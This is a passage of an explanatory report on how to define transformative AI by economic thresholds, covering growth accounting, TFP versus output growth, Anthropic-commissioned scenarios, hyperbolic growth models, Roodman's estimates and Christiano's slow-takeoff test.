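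Economists separate these sources of growth with a method called growth accounting:

**output growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth**

Here α is capital's share of national income, about 0.4 in the United States. Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but not TFP, so they calculate TFP growth as the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) expect that without AI, US TFP would grow by 1% a year, capital by 2% and the labour force by 0.33%. Output would then grow by 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.33, or about 2% a year.

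This explains why an economist might prefer a TFP threshold to an output threshold. Suppose companies build so many data centres that the capital stock grows by 6% a year instead of 2%. Output growth rises by 1.6 percentage points even if the data centres are no more useful than other equipment. RAND, a policy research organisation, notes that more and better equipment raises labour productivity directly but does not always bring lasting gains in efficiency. Such an investment boom does not count towards a TFP threshold unless it also makes production more efficient.

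The same feature could hide a real transformation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which has no technological progress, output could grow by 30% a year with no TFP growth if statisticians counted the AI workers as capital and valued them correctly. The economy would then meet Davidson's threshold but not the economists' much lower one.

This also weakens one explanation that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that AI might raise TFP growth by making cognitive labour abundant. Growth accounting would record much of the new labour as extra capital, so TFP would rise only to the extent that AI did the work more cheaply than people had.

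### Converting the multiple into output growth

The threshold depends on which historical average it multiplies. An average of 1.3% a year gives a threshold of 3.9–6.5%. This is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and output would grow faster. Higher productivity raises output, people invest part of the extra output, and the additional capital raises output again.

If capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, and its share of income stays constant, the accounting formula simplifies to:

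**output growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − α) + labour growth**

With α at 0.4 and the labour force growing by 0.33% a year, TFP growth of 3.9% leads to output growth of 6.8% (3.9 ÷ 0.6 + 0.33). TFP growth of 6.5% leads to output growth of 11.2%.

Other averages are just as reasonable. Korinek and colleagues use an average of 1% since the Second World War. City Journal reports that US labour productivity grew by 2.7% a year from 1950 to 1970 and by 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2022. If capital kept pace with output in both periods, TFP grew at about 60% of those rates, or 1.6% and 0.9%.

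| Historical average for TFP growth | Three to five times the average | Output growth once capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (US, 2004–2022, estimated) | 2.7–4.5% | 4.8–7.8% |
| 1.0% (US, since the war) | 3.0–5.0% | 5.3–8.7% |
| 1.3% (example) | 3.9–6.5% | 6.8–11.2% |
| 1.6% (US, 1950–1970, estimated) | 4.8–8.0% | 8.3–13.7% |

Every figure in the last column is well below Cotra's 20–30%. By the same arithmetic, output growth of 20–30% would require TFP growth of about 12–18% a year, which is nine to fourteen times an average of 1.3%. The comparison is approximate because the table covers the United States, while Cotra's threshold is for the whole world.

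Capital would take decades to adjust fully. Suppose TFP growth jumps from 1% to 6.5% in an economy that starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, invests a quarter of its output, and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year. Output growth would be 7.5% at first, about 9% after ten years and about 10% after twenty. It would reach 11.2% sooner only if people invested a larger share of output.

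The assumption about capital's share matters more. If AI raised that share from 40% to 55%, the same TFP growth threshold of 3.9–6.5% would correspond to output growth of 9.0–14.8%. As the share approached 100%, the growth rate given by the formula would rise without limit, which is how Nordhaus's singularity arises. AI that replaced most labour could therefore turn modest TFP growth into very fast output growth.

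### Anthropic's three scenarios

The figure of 15% a year comes from a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anton Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek also helped write the three-to-five-times definition. The second author, Charles I. Jones, is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's work. The model follows the US economy to the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and do not propose 15% as a threshold for transformative AI.

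Each scenario starts from assumptions about how many of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. The model then works out the effects on growth, wages and employment:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI does or helps with those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
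| Productivity gain when it does | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| **Calculated for 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI handles 60% of the work in half of all tasks, or 30% of all tasks in the economy. Cognitive jobs account for about 62% of employment, so AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. That share is an assumption, and the 15% growth results from it.

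The gain in TFP by 2030 is roughly labour's 60% share of income multiplied by the three assumptions. For the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57 (a 57% gain). The result is the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, because TFP depends only on how far the cost of the task falls. Replacing workers raises output further, though, by increasing the demand for capital.

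Capital accounts for about half of the growth in the extreme scenario. TFP grows by 7.3% in the last year, and nearly all of the other eight percentage points of growth come from a capital stock that ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. If no extra capital were available, GDP would end up roughly 13% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving would suggest. They do so because much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

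About half of the total gain in GDP comes in the final 12 months, because the S-shaped curve of AI adoption is steepest then. The 15% is therefore the growth rate at one point on the curve, where the model stops.

The figure may be too low in other respects. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and any speedup in automation from better research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Davidson's route to explosive growth relied heavily on AI doing research, but growth in this model reaches 15% almost entirely because AI automates and speeds up existing work.

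The model's growth rates are changes in the logarithm of output, which affects comparisons with other thresholds. A logarithmic change of 15.4% is an ordinary increase of 16.6%, and GDP growing at that pace would double in about four and a half years. This growth would pass a 15% rule like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, if that rule applied to the United States instead of the world, but would fall short of 20%.

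The extreme scenario passes the TFP threshold in 2030, with TFP growth of 7.3%, more than seven times the model's 1% average. The substantial scenario falls short at 2.3 times the average, even though its GDP growth of 5.4% would exceed the 4.7% reached in the best year of the 1990s technology boom. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and put their median answers into the model, which gave results close to the substantial scenario. The public's typical expectations for 2030 therefore imply an AI boom that would not count as transformative under the economists' definition.

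### Other economists' definitions

Other economists have recently tended to define transformative AI by what it can do, then calculate how fast the economy might grow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Output growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which the paper puts at 20–30% a year.

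This range matches Cotra's, but it comes from Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. The match only weakly supports Cotra's number. The usual version of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give 41% a year. The paper also names several things that could slow the growth of computing power, including limits on energy supply and on how small chips can be made.

A RAND model projects much lower growth from AI that seems just as capable. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a scenario where AI only assists people with one where AI systems can replace workers entirely and copy themselves. In the second scenario, growth averages 4–6% a year from 2025 to 2045, about 3.8 percentage points higher than in the first. Sytsma notes that this is close to the roughly 5% a year that Jack Clark of Anthropic has suggested artificial general intelligence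 could bring.

After the same adjustment for capital, output growth of 4–6% implies TFP growth of roughly 2–3.5%. That is less than three times an average of 1.3%, so AI able to do any job might not meet even the economists' lower bar. However, Sytsma's figure is an average over 20 years and many simulations. In simulations where AI systems made up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than in the world with assistive AI, fast enough to pass almost any threshold.

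The economists behind the TFP definition don't always use it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a conference they held in September 2025, where they asked other economists to assume that transformative AI already existed. They described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase borrowed from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A growth threshold would have been awkward there, because the speakers had to work out how such AI would affect the economy, including its growth.

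### The case for and against a lower bar

Tripling productivity growth would be extraordinary for a rich country. By City Journal's figures, US labour productivity grew less than twice as fast in the post-war boom as it did from 2004 to 2022. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had already suggested a broad rise in productivity as a sign of transformative AI, using electricity and the internal combustion engine as their models. But Cotra has pointed out that electricity did not measurably raise the long-run growth rate of advanced economies. A technology that tripled TFP growth would raise growth more than the inventions people usually call transformative.

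Korinek and colleagues' results suggest that severe disruption could begin well below 20% growth, so a government that waited for 20% before treating AI as transformative could miss it. In their extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than at its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Even in the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

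A lower bar would also give earlier warning. By the model's approximate formula, annual TFP growth in the extreme scenario reaches 3% around the start of 2028, two years before GDP growth reaches 15%. Part of that lead would disappear in practice, because statisticians must estimate the capital stock before calculating TFP, and a threshold requiring sustained growth takes time to confirm.

The main argument against the lower bar is that it abandons Cotra's tenfold comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Before 1700, output grew mostly because the population did, so productivity grew more slowly than output. Industrialisation therefore probably multiplied TFP growth by more than ten, and a multiple of three to five falls even further short of that.

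Yet the comparison can also support a lower threshold. World growth rose only 3.7-fold if the baseline is the two centuries before 1700, and that is within the economists' range of three to five. Benjamin Jones prefers percentage points to ratios, which leads to a threshold of about 6% output growth, close to the 6.8% that follows from tripling TFP growth of 1.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could have used either argument to defend their multiple.

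China's output grew by 9.5% a year for four decades without AI, a rate within the range that the TFP threshold implies. Fast growth in one country is therefore weak evidence that AI has become transformative, unless that country is already at the technological frontier. But China's economy grew more than thirtyfold in that time and went through much of its own industrial revolution, so growth of about 10% a year can evidently bring change on the scale that Karnofsky had in mind.

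The economists expect that AI could do more than their definition requires. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) released a statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, whose signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates. According to AP, the signatories warned that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. An economy could meet the three-to-five-times threshold for years without changing that much.

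## Converting between growth rates and doubling times when growth accelerates

At a constant 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. But in many models that reach 30% growth, the rate keeps rising, because AI raises output and people invest part of the extra output in more AI. The next doubling then takes less than 2.6 years. How much less depends on how fast the growth rate rises, so converting the rate into a doubling time requires a model of the acceleration.

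*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that people should use doubling times only for exponential growth. Its example is a curve that takes 540 years to double from the year 1000 but has a noticeably different doubling time a century later. This is a good reason to give a starting date with every doubling time, but not to stop using doubling times for non-exponential growth.

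### A growth rate that rises with output

A simple model of accelerating growth makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, dY/dt is how fast it is rising, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = a × Y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b. With b = 0.5, an economy growing at 10% would grow at about 14% once it was twice as large. This is close to Davidson's historical average, a 40% rise in the growth rate with each doubling of output.

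A toy economy in a post for Open Philanthropy shows why larger economies might grow faster. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Output then reaches 36 units, nine times what it was a generation earlier.

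In the model, g is the growth rate at a single moment. If that rate held for a year, output would rise by e^g − 1. An instantaneous rate of 0.262 is therefore equivalent to 30% a year, and a rate of 0.30 to 35%.

When b is above zero, output in this model becomes infinite on a definite date. The quantity Y^(−b) falls by a × b every year, and output is infinite when it reaches zero. That takes Y^(−b) ÷ (a × b) years. Since g = a × Y^b, this simplifies to:

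**time left until output is infinite = 1 ÷ (b × g)**

With b = 0.5 and g = 0.30, output in the model becomes infinite in 6.7 years. Mathematicians call that date a singularity and the curve approaching it a hyperbola. Real output cannot become infinite, but the time left until the singularity is still a convenient way to describe an economy's position on the curve.

### How long the next doubling takes

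When output doubles, Y^(−b) shrinks to 2^(−b) times its old value, and the time left shrinks in the same proportion. The doubling therefore uses up a share 1 − 2^(−b) of the time left:

**next doubling time = (1 − 2^(−b)) ÷ (b × g)**

With b = 0.5, the next doubling takes 0.586 ÷ g, compared with 0.693 ÷ g under constant growth. At an instantaneous rate of 0.30, that is 1.95 years instead of 2.31. At a rate equivalent to 30% a year, it is 2.23 years instead of 2.64. Comparing 1.95 with 2.64 would mix the two kinds of rate and make the effect of acceleration look almost twice as large as it is.

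The percentage error from assuming constant growth depends only on b. With b = 0.5, the next doubling takes 15% less time than the constant-growth formula predicts, whether the economy is growing by 3% or 300% a year. With b = 1, it takes 28% less time.

The error builds up over several doublings. With b = 0.5, each one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before:

| Length of doubling | Growth at the start, as an annual equivalent | Time left at the start |
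|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15.8% | 13.7 years |
| 2.8 years | 23.0% | 9.7 years |
| 2 years | 34.0% | 6.8 years |
| 1.4 years | 51.3% | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 79.6% | 3.4 years |

The first four doublings take 10.2 years in total. If growth stayed at its initial rate of 15.8% a year, they would take 18.9 years. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 13.7 years, which is why output in the model can become infinite by a fixed date.

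The table also shows why thresholds that are equivalent under constant growth are no longer equivalent when growth accelerates. At a constant rate, output doubles in four years if it grows 18.9% a year, but on this path the four-year doubling starts when growth is only 15.8%. An economy could therefore satisfy Cotra's corollary, that output more than doubles within four years, while its current growth rate was still below her 20–30% range. Similarly, a one-year doubling starts when growth is about 80%, rather than the 100% needed at a constant rate.

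### Several growth rates at the same moment

"Growth of 30% a year" can refer to growth at this moment, over one year, or on average over several years. At a constant rate these are all the same. If growth is accelerating, they can be far apart. The table shows an economy with b = 0.5 at the moment when its instantaneous rate is 0.30 and its next doubling will take 1.95 years:

| Measure of growth | Annual rate | Doubling time if that rate were constant |
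|---|---|---|
| Average over the past ten years | 20.1% | 3.8 years |
| Average over the past four years | 26.5% | 2.9 years |
| Past year | 32.3% | 2.5 years |
| Current rate, as an annual equivalent | 35.0% | 2.3 years |
| Year ahead | 38.4% | 2.1 years |

Even the rate for the year ahead gives too long a doubling time, because growth goes on rising after that year ends.

A 30% threshold would therefore be reached on different dates depending on the measure. On this path, growth over the past year passes 30% about half a year after the current rate does, the four-year average 1.8 years after, and the ten-year average 3.9 years after.

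Official statistics add a further delay. A growth figure for a calendar year compares the economy's total output in that year with its total output the year before, so it roughly measures growth from the middle of one year to the middle of the next. If statisticians reported 30% growth for a year, the current rate would already be about 35% by the end of that year.

Growth rates averaged over several years respond more slowly to change but are less sensitive to temporary swings. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled yearly figures in which world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. Growth in individual years ranged from −0.7% in 2009 to 5.8% in 2010. A rebound could meet a single-year threshold, so Erdil and Besiroglu compare output with its previous peak.

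### The time between 20% and 30%

Subtracting the time left at a higher growth rate from the time left at a lower one gives the time the economy takes to go from one to the other:

**time from g₁ to g₂ = (1 ÷ b) × (1 ÷ g₁ − 1 ÷ g₂)**

Growth takes about 3.3 years to rise from 20% to 30% a year with b = 0.5, and 1.7 years with b = 1. The same rise takes seven to nine years in Nordhaus's simulation.

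Most of the time before growth reaches a threshold passes at low growth rates. On the path with b = 0.5, growth takes 57 years to rise from 3% to 20%. The forecast date therefore depends much less on whether a forecaster chooses 20% or 30% as the threshold than on how soon growth begins to rise from its present level.

### Roodman's estimate of the exponent

Roodman estimated b by fitting a model to 35 estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model adds a constant rate of depreciation or appreciation and random shocks to the hyperbolic equation. The shocks allow for events such as plagues, and a setback in one century affects everything that follows. He found b to be 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.46 to 0.65. The estimated depreciation is so slight that, without the shocks, the model is almost exactly the hyperbolic one.

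Roodman's median date for infinite output, starting from output in 2019, is 2047. *Modeling the human trajectory*, his plain-language account of the work for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. According to a note in it, the spread of simulated futures reflects random events and imprecise estimates, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

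The results also change with the data. Roodman preferred to use one figure per decade after 1950, because short-term swings in yearly figures can make the long-term acceleration look weaker. He started in 10,000 BCE because earlier estimates are especially speculative and most of them predate language. His other choices gave these results:

| Data | Exponent b | Standard error | Median date for infinity |
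|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 0.07 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 0.34 | 2028 |

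Other researchers have found higher exponents. Kremer estimated 1.22 for population, using data up to 1960 and a different statistical method. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which implies an exponent of about 1. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that estimating a key parameter from more recent data might remove the hyperbolic growth.

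Roodman's model fits the modern period poorly, underestimating growth in the 19th century and overestimating it in recent decades. At the output level of 2019, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. In Roodman's data, the world economy took 15 years to double from its 1960 level, then 22 years to double again, then 19. If b had been 0.55 throughout, the second and third doublings would have taken about 10 and 7 years.

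Davidson's explanation is that population stopped rising with output, so the estimate of b may no longer apply. AI could make growth accelerate again, but the new exponent might not be 0.55, because it would depend on how well AI systems replaced workers and how quickly research became harder.

Earlier projections of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman, in his plain-language account, describes the date as tongue in cheek. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette later projected a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. They interpreted the slowdown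 in population growth after 1970 as a sign that the world was already moving into a new regime.

### When smooth acceleration passes Christiano's test

Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of output to end before the first one-year doubling starts. In the hyperbolic model, each doubling takes a fixed share of the time left, so the four-year doubling starts with four times as much time left as the one-year doubling.

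Output is proportional to the time left raised to the power −1/b. Between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling, it therefore rises by a factor of

4^(1/b) = 2^(2/b).

If that factor is at least two, the four-year doubling has ended in time. This requires 2/b ≥ 1, or **b ≤ 2**.

| Exponent b | Growth rate after output doubles, as a multiple | Time between the two starts | Rise in output between them | Takeoff |
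|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10.2 years | 16-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 | 6 years | 4-fold | slow |
| 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 years | 2.3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 2-fold | slow, just |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 years | 1.6-fold | fast |

In other words, takeoff is slow if each doubling of output raises the growth rate no more than fourfold. The limit is fourfold because Christiano's test compares a four-year doubling with a one-year doubling; using a three-year doubling instead would make it threefold. His companion test, an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, has the same ratio, so it always gives the same answer on a hyperbolic path.

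All the estimates of b from history are below 2, and Roodman's preferred estimate is far below it. His estimate of 1.70 for output per person is the closest, less than one standard error below 2, but Christiano's test uses total output. Anyone who extrapolates the long-run trend smoothly is therefore assuming a slow takeoff.

Real economies can still fail the test by departing from the trend. AI Impacts found an apparent failure between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it also appears in Roodman's figures, where output doubled in that millennium after rising at most 1.8-fold over the previous four millennia. On his logarithmic chart of the whole period, the arrival of farming is only a small deviation from the fitted line. A curve can therefore fit 12,000 years of history well and still miss the kind of jump that Christiano's test detects.

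Robin Hanson's model of long-run growth, which Roodman also discusses, allows much larger jumps. It treats world output as the sum of several exponential processes, each starting smaller but growing faster than the one before. Hanson suggested that the next process might double within days. Growth in world output would then speed up very little until the new process was nearly as large as the old economy, and a one-year doubling could easily come first.

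Christiano's own example works in the same way, with AI output growing exponentially while human output stays fixed. The local value of b, the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% rise in total output, is then human output divided by AI output. When AI produces a tenth as much as people, b is 10, and it falls to 2 only when AI produces half as much. Total output can therefore accelerate much more steeply than any historical estimate of b implies, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

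A small jump in growth would still pass the test for slow takeoff. Suppose world growth stays at 3% a year and then jumps to a path with b = 0.5. Takeoff is still slow unless the jump takes growth above about 54% a year. If growth rises only to 7%, roughly the rate that Roodman's equation gives for 2019, a four-year doubling has plenty of time to finish before the one-year doubling begins.

### Kokotajlo's date of 2037

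In 2020, Kokotajlo applied Cotra's four-year corollary to Roodman's median path and estimated a date of 2037 for transformative AI. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* describes the method. On a chart of the model's simulated futures, output on the median path reached ten times its 2019 level in about 2040. Kokotajlo measured back along the curve with a ruler and judged that the last doubling before that point had started in about 2037.

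The formulas closely reproduce the measurement. With b = 0.55 and infinite output in 2047, the doubling that starts in 2037, with ten years left, takes 3.2 years. Cotra's corollary allows four years for a doubling. A four-year doubling starts with 12.6 years left, in the middle of 2034, when growth on this path is between 15% and 16% a year. By 2037, growth has reached 20%, the bottom of Cotra's range. Kokotajlo's date therefore fits her growth rate better than the corollary he was using.

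Davidson used the model to estimate when annual growth would first exceed 30% and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. On a smooth path that reaches infinity in 2047, growth passes 30% in about 2040. The two dates need not match, because Davidson's median summarises many possible futures, including random shocks that the smooth path leaves out.

The chart gave about a 20% chance that output would be close to infinite by 2040. Kokotajlo subtracted ten years from that date to get a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though he thought this step might be too hasty. The hyperbolic model gives some support for subtracting the same number of years from each date, because the time from reaching a given growth rate to output becoming infinite depends only on b.

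He did not think anyone should use the result as a forecast. He thought the model was useful mainly for answering people who said that transformative AI would be unprecedented or inconsistent with historical trends. He also pointed out that its predicted date for infinite output kept receding, from 2010 with data up to 1970, to 2031 with data up to 2000, to 2047 with data up to 2019. Kokotajlo suggested moving the median for transformative AI well beyond 2037 and widening the range around it, while allowing that a shift to faster growth could come at any time.

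Growth has remained below the curve since then. If world output were on a smooth path to infinity in 2047, it would grow by about 9% in 2026, but the IMF's October forecast for that year was 3.1%.

If growth starts from its actual 2019 rate of 3% and b stays at 0.55, growth reaches 30% in about 2073. That is more than three decades later than on Roodman's fitted curve, which goes to infinity in 2047. The two calculations differ only in the starting growth rate, which Roodman's equation calculates from the size of the economy and puts at more than twice the actual rate.

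### Acceleration without infinite output

Growth can accelerate forever without output becoming infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes this point about models of AI systems that improve their successors, but the mathematics also applies to output. In one example, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the quantity that is growing. Each doubling then adds the same number of percentage points to the instantaneous growth rate, instead of multiplying it by the same factor. The quantity follows a double exponential, which eventually outpaces any exponential but is finite on every date.

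This model and the hyperbolic one give similar times for a single doubling. Suppose both start with an instantaneous growth rate of 0.30 that is rising equally fast. The next doubling takes 1.95 years in the hyperbolic model (again with b = 0.5) and 1.98 years in the double exponential model. But after 6.7 years, output is infinite in the hyperbolic model and has grown 31-fold in the double exponential model. A forecaster can therefore estimate the next doubling time fairly well without knowing which model is right, but needs to know this to estimate dates several doublings away.

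Christiano's test is also easy to pass on a double-exponential path, where the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year. Takeoff counts as slow as long as that percentage is below about 93%. For takeoff to count as fast, growth would have to rise from, say, 10% to nearly 20% in one year, and then to almost 40% in the next.

Ord argues that infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. AI systems must design better systems, and someone must then build or train them. If a cycle always takes at least a month, output can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. The hyperbolic model requires the cycle time to shrink towards zero. In that model, with b = 0.5, the economy goes from doubling in a year to doubling in a month in just over three years.

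Such limits could also mean that growth meets some thresholds but not others. If the time needed to build power stations and chip factories kept output from doubling in less than two years, growth would level off at about 41% a year. That is well above Cotra's and Davidson's thresholds, but output would never achieve the one-year doubling in Christiano's test.

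## Measuring the speed of growth or the level of output

Growth rates and doubling times measure how fast an economy is growing, while an output-level threshold would measure its size, for example whether world output has reached ten times its 2025 level. An economy can meet one kind of threshold without meeting the other, because it can grow very fast for too short a time to become much larger than it would have been anyway, or become ten times larger through slow growth over a long period.

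### Growth effects and level effects

Economists distinguish growth effects from level effects. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a growth effect as a change in the growth rate that is permanent or lasts a long time. A level effect is a one-time rise in output that doesn't make later growth faster. Output still grows unusually fast during a level effect while it moves from the old path to the new one.

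Suppose world output normally grows by 3% a year, but AI causes a single year of 31% growth before the old rate returns. This level effect meets Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold for explosive growth, but output ends up only 27% larger than it would have been without AI, and takes 70 years to grow tenfold instead of 78. If AI instead raises growth to 6% permanently, this growth effect falls short of every threshold of 15% or more, but output grows tenfold in under 40 years.

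Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed economic models of advanced AI, focusing on its effects on growth. In these models, AI can slow long-run growth, raise it permanently, make it accelerate without limit, or make output infinite by a fixed date. They don't count an AI tool as transformative if it makes researchers more productive once and never improves again. Such a tool raises the level of output but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

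Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so long-run growth in their model depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. If ideas get harder to find at the estimated rate Trammell and Korinek cite, making every researcher ten times as productive would eventually multiply the level of technology by only 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, and would not change its long-run growth rate. At first, though, technology would improve ten times as fast. If it had been improving by 2% a year, the rate would jump to 20%, then fall to about 10% after two years and 4% after ten.

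The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey defines transformative AI as AI that lets capital replace labour well enough for capital to drive growth on its own. With a fixed population and technology improving by 1% a year, long-run growth rises from 1.5% to 20% if machines can do all the work of production and natural resources receive 5% of income. Growth then stays at 20%, the bottom of Cotra's range.

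Automating only research has a much smaller lasting effect. If the population grows by 1% a year, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from about 0.33% to 0.5%. Technology could improve very quickly before settling at that rate, as companies use more computers for research. This burst might meet a growth threshold that the long-run rate never would. Trammell and Korinek think the faster growth could become permanent in practice, because the burst would also speed up the arrival of machines that automate production.

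### A hundredfold rise in output

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how large a level effect AI could have if people still had to do some of the work. They assume that AI makes the automated tasks so cheap that those tasks no longer limit production. If a share f of tasks remains, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ).

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how much a shortage in one task holds back the rest, and lower values mean a worse bottleneck. If a tenth of tasks are left to human workers and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. This is because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and only a tenth as many tasks hold up production.

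As bottlenecks get worse, the factor falls towards 1 ÷ f but never below it. So with a tenth of tasks left, output would always pass a threshold of ten times its starting level. Whether it also passed a growth threshold would depend on how long the change took. A 100-fold rise means average growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, 20% if it takes 25, and less than 10% if it takes 50.

The formula overstates what AI can do because it assumes that machines are infinitely productive. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu also have no good estimate of f. If a quarter of tasks remained unautomated instead of a tenth, output would rise 16-fold. They consider this argument for explosive growth weaker than their others, partly because adoption could take so long that growth never became explosive.

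### A century of progress in a decade

Thresholds for the total amount of change seem uncommon. The main proposals all use growth rates or doubling times. A participant in the debate about Anthropic's revenue named a figure of $10 trillion a year, but that was for AI's revenue and would be only about 8% of world output in 2025.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive "a century in a decade", meaning as much technological progress in ten years as the world would normally make in a hundred. This is a threshold for cumulative change, but it concerns technology instead of output, and they don't offer it as a definition of transformative AI.

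They measure progress by total factor productivity (TFP) and assume it normally grows 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies TFP by about 3.5. To rise that much in ten years, TFP would have to grow about 13% a year, at least twice the rate the three-to-five-times threshold requires. If capital had time to adjust fully, output would grow a little over 20% a year, near the bottom of Cotra's range.

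MacAskill and Moorhouse then worked out how much research this would take. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas also get harder to find, and ten times faster progress uses up the easy ones ten times faster. To keep up the pace, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by 29 over the decade. Together these give

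21.5 × 29 ≈ 620.

In the conservative scenario of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, and total factor productivity (TFP) rises about 50-fold. At the normal rate, that rise in TFP would take more than 300 years. The paper acknowledges Trammell's objection that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If this limit is severe, the same increase in effort might raise TFP growth only to about 20% a year, even before ideas get harder to find. The paper concedes that a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be a clear prediction.

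The factor of ten is again a round number, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to care about speed that doesn't depend on estimates of growth before 1700. They imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology would have sped up, but people would still think, argue and hold meetings at the old pace. This is a good argument for a threshold based on speed, but not for ten in particular, since a fivefold speedup, with a missile crisis lasting 62 hours, would also be alarming.

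The threshold requires total factor productivity (TFP) to rise 3.5-fold by a deadline, but the growth doesn't have to be steady. Five years of ordinary growth followed by five years of extremely fast growth could qualify.

### Waiting for output to grow tenfold

At a constant growth rate g, output takes ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g) years to reach ten times its starting level. A second version of the test compares output with what it would have been if growth had stayed at 3%:

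| Constant growth per year | Years to ten times starting output | Years to ten times the output on a 3% path |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77.9 | never |
| 6% | 39.5 | 80.2 |
| 15% | 16.5 | 20.9 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 9.9 |

An economy that jumps to 20% growth meets Cotra's growth-rate threshold immediately but takes 12.6 years to reach ten times its starting output. It gets there sooner if growth keeps accelerating. If each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 40%, as in Davidson's historical average, output takes 7.5 years to grow tenfold after growth passes 20%, and 5.2 years after it passes 30%.

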